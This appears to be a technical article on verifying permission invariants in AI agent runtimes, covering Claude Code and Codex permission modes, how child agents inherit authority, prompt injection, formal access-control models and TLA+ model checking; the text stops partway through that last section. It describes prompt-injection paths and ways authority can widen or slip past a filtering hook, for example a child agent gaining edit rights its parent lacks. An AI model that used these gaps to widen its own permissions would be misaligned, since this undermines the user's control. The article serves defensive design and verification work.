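# Verifying and testing permission invariants in AI agent runtimes

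## How an agent runtime grants and passes on permissions

An AI agent is a language model that does a task by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands or send email. The model produces only text. A separate program, called the agent runtime or harness, reads that text, carries out the actions it requests, stores the conversation state and starts further agents on demand. An agent's authority is the set of actions on files, networks and accounts that the runtime will carry out for it.

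A permission invariant is a statement about authority that must hold in every state the runtime can reach. Two are especially important when agents delegate work and read material from strangers. The first is that a child agent, meaning one that another agent started, never holds more authority than its parent. Otherwise a restricted agent could hand a forbidden job to a less restricted child. The second is that once an agent reads untrusted content, such as a web page or an outside email, its trust level never rises for the rest of the turn, which runs from a user's message to the agent's final reply. Otherwise the restrictions could lapse before the agent acted on what it had read. Both invariants describe ordinary software, so engineers can check them even though nobody can predict what the model will request.

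### The path of a tool call

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The model edits the code and then outputs a structured request to run `git push origin main` with the shell tool. The command has not run yet. The runtime first parses the request and decides what to do with it.

Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists five steps for deciding whether an agent built on the Agent SDK may make a tool call. The SDK is a programming library that shares its permission system with the coding agent Claude Code. First, hooks, which are small programs that a developer attaches, run and can deny the call. Second, the runtime checks the deny rules, and a rule against `git push` blocks a push in every mode. Third, it applies the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. `bypassPermissions` approves every call that reaches this step, while `acceptEdits` approves file edits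 and a few filesystem commands inside the working directory. A push is neither, so in `acceptEdits` mode the runtime goes on to the fourth step and checks the allow rules. If none matches, the fifth step is to call a function that can ask the user for approval. In `dontAsk` mode, the runtime denies the call without asking.

The order of permission checks is easy to get wrong. If a developer lists `Read` as the only allowed tool and also sets `bypassPermissions`, the list restricts nothing. It only approves tools in advance, and `bypassPermissions` then approves every tool not on it. Anthropic specifically warns about this combination.

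In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same push is subject to two layers of control that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes, a sandbox and an approval policy. The sandbox limits what a command can technically do once it runs. By default, the command can write only inside the workspace and has no network access. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask before acting. A push needs the network, so Codex asks under the default settings. The operating system enforces the sandbox, through Seatbelt on macOS and through bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. OpenAI notes that tools such as git, package managers and test runners inherit the same limits when Codex runs them. This inheritance matters because the runtime receives only one line of text, while the command behind it may launch dozens of processes without further permission checks by the runtime.

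Stored settings affect every step, and they are seldom all in one place. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes Codex's newer permission profiles, which are in beta. An organisation's file and a user's file can each add directories to the same profile, and both sets apply. A specific path overrides a broad one, so a profile can deny `~/Documents` but allow writing to `~/Documents/codex`. Deny takes precedence only between entries for the same path, whereas a deny rule in Anthropic's SDK overrides any allow rule. To work out an agent's authority, one must therefore combine several files under the product's own precedence rules. An agent that could edit those files could widen its own authority for the next session, which is a good reason for Codex to keep the `.codex` folder read-only by default inside a writable workspace.

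Approvals also change the permission state. If a background child in Claude Code asks for permission and the user picks an answer that lasts for the session, the grant covers the whole session, including the main conversation, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. A child's request can therefore expand its parent's permissions. Codex and Claude Code can also let a model decide in place of the user. Codex can route approval requests to a reviewer agent, and in Claude Code's `auto` mode a classifier judges commands. If Codex's reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run.

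After the command runs, the runtime adds the output to the conversation, and the model produces its next request. This loop may repeat many times in a single turn.

### What a child agent starts with

During a turn, the model may send the runtime a request to start another agent. In Claude Code, the child normally begins with a fresh conversation, which does not include what the parent has read. The child receives its own system prompt, a task message written by the parent model, the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the repository's status and any skills (packaged instructions) named in its definition. The exception is a fork, which copies the parent's conversation and exact set of tools. Children can start their own children, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. The default in Codex is one layer, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

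A child agent that starts with a fresh conversation can still receive untrusted instructions. If its parent has read a hostile web page, the parent's task message may include instructions from that page. The child's final report can pass hostile instructions back to the parent in the same way. Claude Code scans each child's final report, breaks up text that imitates the runtime's own markers, and puts a warning line above a report that mentions permission settings. A header adds that instructions in the report carry no authority from the user. Anthropic says the scan does not determine whether content is malicious or change what a resulting tool call may do. A trust label, which records whether untrusted content has influenced a conversation, would have to accompany messages in both directions.

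### How Claude Code and Codex set a child's permissions

In Claude Code, the file that defines a child can name a permission mode. Whether that mode takes effect depends on the mode of the main conversation, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026:

| Main conversation's mode | Child's mode | Can the mode let the child do more? |
|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions`, `acceptEdits` or `auto` | The same; the runtime ignores the child's file | No |
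| `plan` (read-only exploration) | `plan`, with an exception for members of agent teams | No, outside agent teams |
| `default` (asks the user) | The mode in the child's file, except `bypassPermissions` | Yes: under `acceptEdits` it edits files without asking |
| `dontAsk` (refuses instead of asking) | The mode in the child's file, except `bypassPermissions` | Yes: under `acceptEdits` it makes edits that the parent cannot make |

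The last row is a clear exception to the first invariant. A parent in `dontAsk` mode, with no rule that allows edits, can start a child that edits files in the working directory. Anthropic added the `bypassPermissions` exception only in version 2.1.267. In earlier versions, a definition file could turn off a child's permission prompts even when its parent still had to ask for permission.

A child agent can also have tools that the parent conversation never receives, because the child's definition file can connect it to servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting outside tools. In definitions from third-party plugins, Claude Code ignores the fields for MCP servers, permission modes and hooks, for security reasons according to Anthropic.

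In these exceptions, the child's extra authority arguably comes from the person who wrote or accepted the definition file, rather than from the parent. But the parent model decides when to start the child and writes its task, so it benefits from every edit the child can make. The model can also write definition files when a user asks for one, and Claude Code usually picks up a changed file within seconds. An analysis that treats those files as fixed and trustworthy misses a path an attacker might use.

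In Codex, a child agent inherits its parent's current sandbox policy. When Codex spawns the child, it also reapplies any changes the user made live during the session, including `--yolo`, the flag that removes both the sandbox and approvals. These live changes override the child's own file. The child then has no more authority than its parent, but a file that marks an agent as read-only no longer guarantees a read-only agent. A custom agent's file can otherwise override the inherited sandbox, and OpenAI gives read-only as the example. OpenAI's documentation (as of May 2026) does not specify whether a file can also request a wider sandbox than the parent's when the parent's limits come from stored settings rather than a live choice. If Codex cannot show the user a prompt, an action that needs new approval fails and the error goes back to the parent.

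Mistral's documentation for its Vibe agent states that a child's tool rules can make it more restricted than the session, "never less". This specifies the intended behavior but doesn't show that the implementation follows it. *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (2026), citing the release notes, reports that Codex version 0.170.0, released on November 18, 2026, fixed child threads that had lost existing sandbox restrictions.

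A parent's authority may shrink after the child has started, so the rule that a child never has more authority than its parent could apply only at the moment of spawning or at every moment afterwards. When a certain kind of grant between agents is removed, the OpenClaw runtime blocks later actions that depended on it but does not roll back effects already under way.

### Prompt injection and the worst-case model

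In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page, a code comment or a tool's output. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), points out that this works because a language model takes in its user's instructions and its data as one stream of text, which blurs the line between them. Telling the model to ignore planted instructions helps only until someone finds wording that gets round it. Silverlock writes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, that "a boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." A security analysis therefore assumes that the model may request any action, with any arguments, at any time. This assumption also covers honest mistakes and a model with bad aims, so the analyst doesn't have to determine which of these caused a request.

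Shi and colleagues draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same unpredictability, arguing that static access control is structurally incapable of governing agents. To support this, they imagine an agent told to ignore all outside input, simulate a program, and delete the root directory if and only if that program halts. A verifier that could classify every agent as safe or unsafe would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

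The proof rules out only a single procedure that gives the right answer for all agents, so a proof about one particular program is still possible. The agent in the construction must also request the deletion from the runtime. If the runtime never grants it, the root directory survives whether or not the simulated program halts. The worry still applies to what an agent does within its permissions. For example, a simple permission check that lets an agent read email does not distinguish between summarising meeting notes and searching for password-reset links.

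### Reference monitors and the trusted base

In security engineering, a reference monitor is the component that checks each action before it happens. Complete mediation means that no action can reach its target without passing through that component. Without it, even a flawless check gives little protection. Silverlock gives the example of a runtime that vets every tool call perfectly while the agent can still open an arbitrary connection to the internet. His design therefore enforces the same policy in the harness and at the network, and he states that the guarantee depends on nothing being able to bypass mediation.

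An example in Anthropic's documentation shows how mediation can fail. A child agent may run shell commands but should only read a database, so a hook searches each command for words such as `INSERT` and `DELETE` and blocks any match. The hook checks only the text of the command, so it misses a `DELETE` inside a script that the command runs. If the hook's file lacks permission to execute, the hook fails without blocking the call. And in a project folder that the user has not yet marked as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in the child's definition file but still runs the child.

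A guarantee's trusted base is everything it depends on that is assumed to be correct without being checked. In the database example, this includes the runtime, the operating system, the hook's search pattern and file permissions, and the folder's trust setting. For a Codex command, it includes Seatbelt or bubblewrap. A remote MCP server has its own access that the runtime cannot see, so the trusted base for any claim about what happens behind the server must also include the server.

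### Testing some runs, verifying all of them

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks what happens. It can show that an invariant fails, but a pass shows only that the invariant held in those runs. Verification aims to show that the invariant holds in every run, either of the program itself or of a model, which is a simplified description of the program.

Claude Code has six permission modes. If the main conversation can be in any of them and has a chain of three children, each with a file that names one of the six modes or none, there are 6 × 7³ = 2,058 combinations, and a test suite could run all of them. But the user may also approve something partway through, the host program may change the mode during the session (the SDK permits this, with immediate effect), and two children may finish in either order. The number of possible histories soon becomes too large for any test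 suite to cover, and a permission bug may appear only when events happen in one particular order.

A different risk of verifying a model instead of the program is that the bug may be missing from the model. A model based on OpenAI's documentation, in which children inherit the sandbox, would have passed a check of the first invariant even though the shipped program was dropping restrictions from some child threads.

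Either kind of check is possible because the runtime's rules are deterministic. The same stored state and request always produce the same answer, and an engineer can read the code that computes it. The analysis treats the language model as a source of arbitrary requests. It also allows every possible outcome for other things it cannot predict, such as a user's click or the order in which two children finish. An invariant that holds for every possible sequence of these requests and events also holds for the sequences that a real model produces, with or without an injected prompt. The analysis lets an automatic reviewer approve anything, so an invariant that depends on the reviewer's good judgment correctly fails the check.

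## Stating the invariants so that a machine can check them

A program cannot check the sentence "a child agent never holds more authority than its parent" as written. The sentence leaves unclear what "more" means when one agent may write files and another may use the network, and whether "never" covers a parent that loses a permission after its child has started. Different answers give different formulas, and a runtime can satisfy one while violating another.

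### An order on authority

In the simplest model, an agent's authority is a set of permissions, and one agent has at most as much authority as another if its set is a subset of the other's. An agent with {read} is below an agent with {read, write}. Agents with {read, write} and {read, net} are incomparable, because each can do something the other cannot. The subset relation, written ≤, is a partial order: a ≤ a; if a ≤ b and b ≤ a, then a = b; and if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c. Numbered privilege levels would be unsuitable because they would rank the two incomparable agents. The higher-ranked agent could then start the other as its child and give it a permission that the parent lacks.

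Real grants contain more than one set. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for passing permissions between agents in a workflow, lets a parent create a child grant only if all of these conditions hold:

- purpose(child) ≤ purpose(parent)
- labels(child) ⊆ labels(parent)
- operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)
- sinks(child) ⊆ sinks(parent)
- depth(child) < depth(parent)

Labels are the kinds of data an agent may handle, sinks are the places it may send data, and depth limits how many more times it can delegate. An orchestrator that may summarise confidential contracts and send the result to the user or to an internal destination can start a formatter that sends only to the user. If the formatter's grant also lists an outside webhook as a sink, DelegateGuard rejects the grant, however narrow the rest of it is.

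Comparing each child with its parent separately is not enough for budgets. A parent with 100 units left could start two children with 80 each. Both would pass the comparison, yet together they could spend 160. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture, therefore requires the budgets of all concurrent children to add up to no more than the parent's remaining budget. The accounting must also be atomic, so that two requests cannot spend the same units.

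For many such orders, any two grants have a greatest grant below both, called their meet. The meet of two sets is their intersection. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows that grants with a goal, a task phase, resources, effect types and a budget have a meet, computed component by component. When a request exceeds the parent's authority, a runtime can therefore reduce it to the meet of the two. It can also refuse the request, as *L3M* (2026), a runtime with machine-checked proofs, does.

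The difficult components are those that aren't plain lists of names. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the example that permission to read customer case 123 is narrower than permission to read all support records. A program cannot tell this from the two phrases. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) offers a framework for delegation but says that the ordering of scopes depends on the domain. Codex's path rules raise the same problem, because a profile can deny access to a folder and allow writing to a folder inside it. It is safest to compare the sets of actions that the rules allow, rather than the text of the rules.

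The notation must also match what tools really do. Suppose a tool called `read_page` also posts usage data to a server. An agent without `net` can then send data over the network, and comparing permission names will not reveal it. Zhang and Zhang make this assumption explicit in a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ the user's ceiling

The hidden posting breaks the first inclusion. The theorem that no change in an agent can produce effects above the ceiling also assumes complete mediation, delegation that only narrows authority, and a monitor that the agent cannot alter.

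### The two formulas

Let auth(a, t) be the authority of agent a at step t, where a step is one change in the runtime's state, such as a tool call, an approval or the start of a child. The first invariant is then, for every step t and every running child c with parent p:

auth(c, t) ⊆ auth(p, t)

Let trust(a, t) be 1 as long as no untrusted content has influenced agent a's conversation, and 0 afterwards. The second invariant is, for any two consecutive steps within one turn:

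trust(a, t+1) ≤ trust(a, t)

A runtime that ignores untrusted content altogether satisfies the trust formula, because a bit that always stays at 1 never rises. The prose version takes for granted that reading a hostile page lowers trust, and the formula does not. It needs a companion: if agent a reads untrusted content at step t, then trust(a, t+1) = 0. With both in place, the bit stays at 0 from the first such reading to the end of the turn. (How labels combine when agents exchange messages, and when a reset is legitimate, are further rules.)

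Strictly speaking, an invariant describes one state, but the trust formula compares two. An analyst can express the requirement as an ordinary invariant by adding a bit called `seen` to the model. The model sets the bit when the agent reads untrusted content and clears it only when a new turn begins. The invariant is then: if seen(a) = 1, then trust(a) = 0. The runtime does not need to store this bit.

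### Versions that sound alike

All the conditions below are reasonable readings of "a child never has more authority than its parent". In the table, s is the step at which the child starts and t is any step from then on.

| Version | Condition | What the runtime may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | auth(c, s) ⊆ auth(p, s) | The child gains permissions later |
| Snapshot | auth(c, t) ⊆ auth(p, s) | The child keeps a permission that its parent has lost |
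| At all times | auth(c, t) ⊆ auth(p, t) | Nothing beyond the parent's current authority |
| With human grants | auth(c, t) ⊆ auth(p, t) ∪ human(c, t) | A user gives the child something that its parent lacks |
| With delay d | Every permission in auth(c, t) belonged to the parent at some step from t − d to t | The child keeps a revoked permission for up to d steps |

*AGENTCAP* (2026), a system of signed permission tokens, uses the snapshot version, comparing each token with a copy of its parent's constraints from the time of delegation. It then checks every token in the chain for revocation, so revoking a parent's token stops the child too. If a system instead removed one permission from the parent's current constraints but left the parent's token valid, the snapshot comparison alone would not detect the change.

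The at-all-times version also limits a child by every ancestor. If agent 3's permissions are within agent 2's and agent 2's are within agent 1's at the same step, then agent 3's are within agent 1's. This reasoning fails for the at-start version because the two inclusions hold at different steps, and agent 1 may have lost a permission in between. An analyst must also decide what happens when a parent finishes before its child. *L3M* retires the whole subtree with the parent. Even there, the simplest ancestor rule, which limits each agent to the root's stored grant, proved false one level down.

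Human approvals require an exception. If a child needs broader authority than its parent has, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires an independent authority to grant the excess separately, and does not count it as delegation. In the formula, human(c, t) stands for such grants, and only a person's action may change it. Otherwise a runtime could record any excess permission there and pass the check. A permission mode in a Claude Code definition file is a human grant if a person wrote the file, but not if the model did.

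An approval can also raise the authority of parent and child together, as Claude Code's session-wide grants do. The child's authority is still within its parent's, but both can do more than before. To limit this as well, Zhang and Zhang distinguish the ceiling set by the user's grant from the active authority beneath it. Active authority can shrink at any time but can grow only on specified evidence, and only a new user grant can raise the ceiling. If an agent can produce the evidence itself, for instance by passing its own tests, the ceiling is the only guaranteed limit against an attacker.

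Revocation needs its own requirement because a runtime could narrow authority at every delegation hop and still have no way to revoke it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of gaps in multi-agent security, lists "each delegation hop can only narrow authority" and revoking authority promptly as separate goals. Immediate revocation may be impossible when a task is disconnected, so *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* records the longest revocation delay allowed for a grant.

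Someone might use a language model to translate the rules from prose into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, identifies specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL, a language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, and translating permission rules is a different task. But a well-formed formula can still express the wrong version of a rule, and a checker can then pass a runtime that should fail. One simple precaution is to write down a run that should violate the rule and confirm that the formula rejects it.

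### Three agents and three permissions

A small example is enough to produce such a run. Agent 1 starts agent 2, and agent 2 starts agent 3. Each agent i has one trust bit and a set of permissions Pᵢ drawn from read, write and net. Pᵢ is empty until agent i starts.

Three permissions give 2³ = 8 possible sets, and the trust bit doubles this to 16 states per agent. Three agents together have 16³ = 4,096 possible states. We can count the states with P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁ one permission at a time. Either no agent holds the permission, only agent 1 does, agents 1 and 2 do, or all three agents do. That makes 4 allowed patterns for each permission and 4³ = 64 for all three permissions. The trust bits have 8 combinations, so 64 × 8 = 512 states satisfy the invariant, or one in eight.

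Now suppose that the user revokes a permission halfway through:

| Step | Event | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | At the start | At all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Agent 1 is running | read, write, net | none | none | True | True |
| 1 | Agent 1 starts agent 2 | read, write, net | read, net | none | True | True |
| 2 | The user revokes net from agent 1 | read, write | read, net | none | True | **False** |
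| 3 | Agent 2 starts agent 3 | read, write | read, net | net | True | **False** |

The at-start version stays true throughout, because each child's permissions were within its parent's when it started. But at step 3, agent 2 gives a new agent network access after the user has taken that access away from the top agent. A runtime that compares permissions only when a child starts would allow all of this.

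A checker cannot evaluate the at-start version from step 2 alone, because the same permissions could have come from a legal start followed by a revocation, or from an illegal start. The checker has to examine the step that starts the child, or keep a copy of the parent's permissions from that moment. Keeping copies for both children multiplies the number of states by 8 × 8, to 262,144.

The runtime could restore the at-all-times version by removing net from all three agents in a single step. If it must remove net from one agent at a time, starting with agent 3 and working upwards avoids states that violate the invariant, but agent 1 keeps net slightly longer. Starting with agent 1 would create such states. A runtime can also leave the stored sets alone and compute P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃ each time agent 3 makes a call, so that agent 3 loses net as soon as agent 1 does.

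### Properties of one run and of two

All the versions in the first table are safety properties, which in computer science means that each rules out some bad event. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite prefix that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it. In the example, the first two steps are such a prefix, because whatever happens later, agent 2 has held a permission that its parent lacked.

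An engineer can prove a safety property by finding a statement that holds at the start, that every possible step preserves, and that implies the property. If the property fails, the counterexample is always a finite list of steps that the engineer can read and replay.

A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, and no finite part of a run can refute it. "Every revocation eventually takes effect" is a liveness property, because after any wait the revocation might still arrive. "Every revocation takes effect within d steps" is a safety property, so a requirement for "prompt" revocation becomes much easier to check once it specifies a number of steps. But a runtime can trivially satisfy both permission invariants, which are safety properties, by refusing every request.

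Ordinary access control fits this scheme. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines it as a condition on single runs, requiring the permission table to contain the rights each operation needs just before that operation happens. The paper treats "no network write after reading a file" the same way. A rule that cuts off network access once the trust bit falls to 0 is also a condition on single runs.

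Noninterference requires that one kind of input have no effect on a protected output, and it cannot be checked from a single run. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then writes "approved" to a file. Whether the page influenced the file depends on what the agent would have written in a different run, without the page. Clarkson and Schneider therefore define such requirements, which they call hyperproperties, over the whole set of runs a system can produce. In the version of noninterference they take from earlier work, every run must have a partner without the secret inputs but with the same public events. For agents, untrusted content takes the place of the secret inputs. The trust bit avoids comparing runs by treating every agent that has read the page as influenced, even if the agent would have written "approved" anyway.

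A checker can still verify some hyperproperties by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as one larger system. This technique is called self-composition, and *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* applies it with existing tools for TLA, a logic for describing systems. Two copies of the three-agent example have 4,096² = 16,777,216 states, which a computer can still handle.

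Code that produces only runs its design allows inherits every single-run property of the design, but it may not inherit a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a design that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. An implementation that always outputs the secret bit produces only runs the design allows, but it leaks the secret. This problem doesn't affect hyperproperties that a finite set of finite runs can refute.

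### What no algorithm can decide

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that, even with the rules and the property written as formulas, no algorithm can decide for every permission system whether the property holds. Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a process or an agent, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object.

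Commands change the table. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. Commands contain no loops and may run in any order. A right leaks if some command enters it into a cell that did not contain it. The question is whether any sequence of commands leads to a leak.

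These simple commands can imitate any computer program. The proof represents each cell of a Turing machine's tape by a subject, and the symbol in the cell by a right that the subject has over itself. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. Another right marks the position of the machine's head and its current state. Each kind of move has its own command, and a command creates a new subject when the head runs off the end of the tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that detected leaks would solve the halting problem.

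Harrison and colleagues stressed that an engineer can still prove a particular system safe. Later work has mapped which restrictions make a general algorithm possible:

| Restriction | Can an algorithm decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| One operation per command | Yes |
| No creation of subjects or objects | Yes, but possibly very slowly |
| No deletion or destruction, up to two tests per command | No |
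| No deletion or destruction, one test per command | Yes |
| No child has more rights than its parent, and no cycles of creation between types | Yes |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the size of the graph |

Allowing only one operation per command is too strict for most real systems, since a command could not both create a file and record its owner. The restriction on children is far more relevant to agents. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* describes it in a review of earlier results. It combines attenuation with a ban on cycles, so if type A can create type B, then type B cannot create type A, even through its descendants. A runtime with a fixed depth limit has no such cycles if the analyst uses an agent's depth as its type. Attenuation is therefore useful both as a security goal and as a design rule that can make other questions about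 the system decidable. The decidability result assumes a particular set of operations for copying and creating rights, so an analyst would have to show that the runtime's rules fit that set.

The 1976 paper contains the same kind of ambiguity that separates the at-start and at-all-times versions. Its informal question is whether a right can appear in a cell "where it did not exist before", and Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that "before" can mean in the previous state or in the starting state. If a user revokes net from agent 2 and later restores it, the restoration is a leak under the first reading but not the second. They prove that the question is undecidable in general under either reading. They also found and fixed an error in the 1976 proof about systems with one operation per command, which had assumed that deletions could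 never matter.

### Take-grant systems

*Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes the take-grant model as a direct response to the 1976 result. The model replaces freely defined commands with four fixed rules for changing a graph whose arrows carry rights. If x has the right *take* over y, x can acquire any right that y has. If x has the right *grant* over y, x can give y any right that x has. A subject can also create a new node and give itself any rights over it, or remove its own rights over another node.

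These rules can move authority in unexpected directions. Suppose a parent can grant rights to its child, and the child alone has net. The parent has no right to take anything from the child, but it can still get net if the child cooperates:

1. The parent creates a shared folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The parent gives the child the grant right over the folder.
3. The child grants net to the folder.
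4. The parent takes net from the folder.

A group of subjects linked by take or grant arrows, in either direction, can therefore share every right that any of them has. This makes the decision procedure fast, because it can look for suitable paths in the starting graph without exploring the unlimited new nodes that subjects might create.

Snyder distinguishes *can-share*, whether a subject can obtain a right if everyone cooperates, from *can-steal*, whether it can do so when no original owner of the right grants it to anybody. For agents exposed to prompt injection, can-share is the safer question to check, since an injected instruction may lead an owner to grant whatever the rules permit. The answer applies only to a runtime that follows take-grant rules. Permission modes and deny rules with their own precedence do not obviously fit them.

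### The undecidability arguments about agents

A runtime can enforce a safety property without predicting what the agent will do. It can allow `ls -la` and refuse `rm -rf /` when the agent requests it. Shi and colleagues use the halting problem to argue against permissions that adapt to the context, as well as fixed ones. They argue that checking only the next action may approve a harmless `ls -la` that prepares the way for `rm -rf /`, and that predicting the whole sequence requires solving the halting problem. For safety properties, this objection applies only when each step is permitted and the combination causes the harm.

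Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, trace the difficulty to the loop between model and tools. They describe an agent that runs a program and requests a dangerous one only if the first finishes, so predicting the dangerous request requires predicting whether the first program halts. They also show that no filter can block all programs that behave like a given dangerous one while allowing all others. A list of approved tools doesn't help if one of the tools is an interpreter, because the dangerous program can be passed to it as input.

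The title of Franco and Gershenson's paper goes further than these results. They define danger by what a program computes, which no algorithm can recognise in general. The permission invariants concern rights that the runtime stores and effects that it can block, so checking whether a request needs "net" can be a simple lookup. An operating system's sandbox can likewise stop a network connection without working out what the interpreter is computing. Franco and Gershenson also prove that safety becomes decidable if contexts, values and running times are bounded and a terminating procedure can recognise the forbidden requests. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a moderate amount of memory, but all known methods can take exponential time in the worst case.

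Pérez-Acle (2026) shows in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that running a program will eventually expose any violation of a simple prohibition, but no method can certify every safe program. One example is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Proving this program safe means proving Goldbach's conjecture. For confidentiality, a form of noninterference, no method can confirm every violation either, because an output that seems to be missing may only be late.

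Pérez-Acle also describes how a gatekeeper can work without judging every program correctly. It needs a checkable set that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, and it can either allow or refuse the remaining cases. For example, a runtime can refuse the Goldbach program's forbidden action without resolving Goldbach's conjecture.

### Replacing the language model with an arbitrary chooser

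To apply the same idea to the whole agent, an analyst formally describes the language model in its worst case, as a component that can make any request at any step. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, an essay on agent orchestration, describes the model as a nondeterministic process that may return any string. *Delegation Without Trust* makes the equivalent assumption that an attacker may fully control every model's output. In the 1976 model, commands could come in any order, which was an early version of this assumption.

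In the three-agent example, the chooser can ask to start a child with any of the eight permission sets, read untrusted content, or call a tool that needs read, write or net. Infinitely many strings reduce to these few requests once the runtime parses them. Franco and Gershenson's agent poses no special problem because some runs of the chooser make the dangerous request immediately. The checker therefore only has to determine whether the runtime would grant that request, not whether the earlier program halts.

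The number of agents is fixed too, so the model has finitely many states and a computer can visit all of them. Harrison and colleagues proved that, for systems without creation such as this one, leakage is decidable but PSPACE-complete. The number of states grows quickly. With n agents, k permissions and one trust bit each, there are 2 to the power n(k + 1) states, so five agents with ten permissions have 2⁵⁵, about 36 quadrillion. A check of three agents may also miss a bug that needs a fourth, unless someone has shown separately that three are enough.

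Assuming an arbitrary chooser also has drawbacks. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* warns that some counterexamples may depend on outputs that no real model would produce, and that these are hard to tell from real flaws. This seems a weak reason to dismiss a counterexample to a permission invariant, because an attacker who controls a web page can try many wordings and needs only one to work. The objection is stronger for usefulness. An arbitrary chooser may never request anything helpful, so a checker cannot use it to show that an agent will finish its task.

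The two invariants also do not cover everything agents can do together. Suppose agent 1 has the read and net permissions, and it starts one child with only read and another with only net. Both children's permissions are within their parent's. The first child can still read a private file and report its contents to agent 1, which can pass them to the second child to send out. Each transfer respects the order on authority, so preventing the leak requires a rule about where the information may go.

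## Model checking the runtime's design

A model checker is a program that visits every state a finite model can reach and tests an invariant in each one. The engineer supplies the model's starting states, the steps it can take, and the invariant. The checker either confirms that no reachable state violates the invariant or lists steps that lead to a violation. Model checking is the most common algorithm behind verification tools in the agent safety research that Dantas and colleagues surveyed.

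### How the search works

TLA+ is a language for describing systems as states and steps, and TLC is its model checker. Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, trace TLC partly to an attempt to prove a multiprocessor's memory protocol correct by hand, which took two person-years and about 6,000 lines of proof. They wanted a tool that would catch wrong invariants before anyone tried to prove them. It works as follows:

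1. Generate every initial state, check the invariant in each, and put them all in a queue and in a set of visited states.
2. Take the first state from the queue and compute every state that a single action can produce from it.
3. Skip any state already in the visited set. Check the invariant in each new one, record which state it came from, and add it to the set and the queue.
4. If a state violates the invariant, follow the records back to an initial state and print the path. If the queue runs empty, every reachable state satisfies the invariant.

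The queue makes the search visit all states one step from the start, then all states two steps away, and so on. TLA+'s *Model-Checking Safety Properties* compares this to a ripple spreading across a pond. The first violation it finds therefore has the shortest possible path, which makes the bug much easier to understand. TLC guarantees the shortest path only when it runs a single worker thread.

To save memory, TLC's visited set holds a 64-bit fingerprint of each state instead of the state itself. If two states had the same fingerprint, TLC would wrongly skip one of them. With random fingerprints, the chance of any such collision among 2.7 million states is about one in five million.

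### Three agents in TLA+

The example with three agents and three permissions fits on one page. The agents form a chain, and `n` is the number of agents now running. `P`, `trust` and `seen` each hold one entry per agent. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "there is some" and `\A` means "for all".

```
Init == /\ n = 1
        /\ P = <<{"read", "write", "net"}, {}, {}>>
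        /\ trust = <<1, 1, 1>>
        /\ seen = <<0, 0, 0>>

Start(S) == /\ n < 3
            /\ S \subseteq P[n]
            /\ n' = n + 1
            /\ P' = [P EXCEPT ![n+1] = S]
            /\ trust' = [trust EXCEPT ![n+1] = trust[n]]
            /\ UNCHANGED seen

Revoke(r) == /\ r \in P[1]
             /\ P' = [P EXCEPT ![1] = P[1] \ {r}]
             /\ UNCHANGED <<n, trust, seen>>

ReadUntrusted(a) == /\ a <= n
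                    /\ trust' = [trust EXCEPT ![a] = 0]
                    /\ seen' = [seen EXCEPT ![a] = 1]
                    /\ UNCHANGED <<n, P>>

EndTurn == /\ n' = 1
           /\ P' = <<P[1], {}, {}>>
           /\ trust' = <<1, 1, 1>>
           /\ seen' = <<0, 0, 0>>

Next == \/ \E S \in SUBSET {"read", "write", "net"} : Start(S)
        \/ \E r \in {"read", "write", "net"} : Revoke(r)
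        \/ \E a \in 1..3 : ReadUntrusted(a)
        \/ EndTurn

Attenuation == P[2] \subseteq P[1] /\ P[3] \subseteq P[2]
TrustFalls  == \A a \in 1..3 : seen[a] = 1 => trust[a] = 0
```

The language model is represented only in `Next`, where it can choose any action and any set `S`. The line `S \subseteq P[n]` is the runtime's check on a new child. If the request fails this check, the action is unavailable and nothing changes. A child starts with its parent's trust bit because the parent writes the child's task message.

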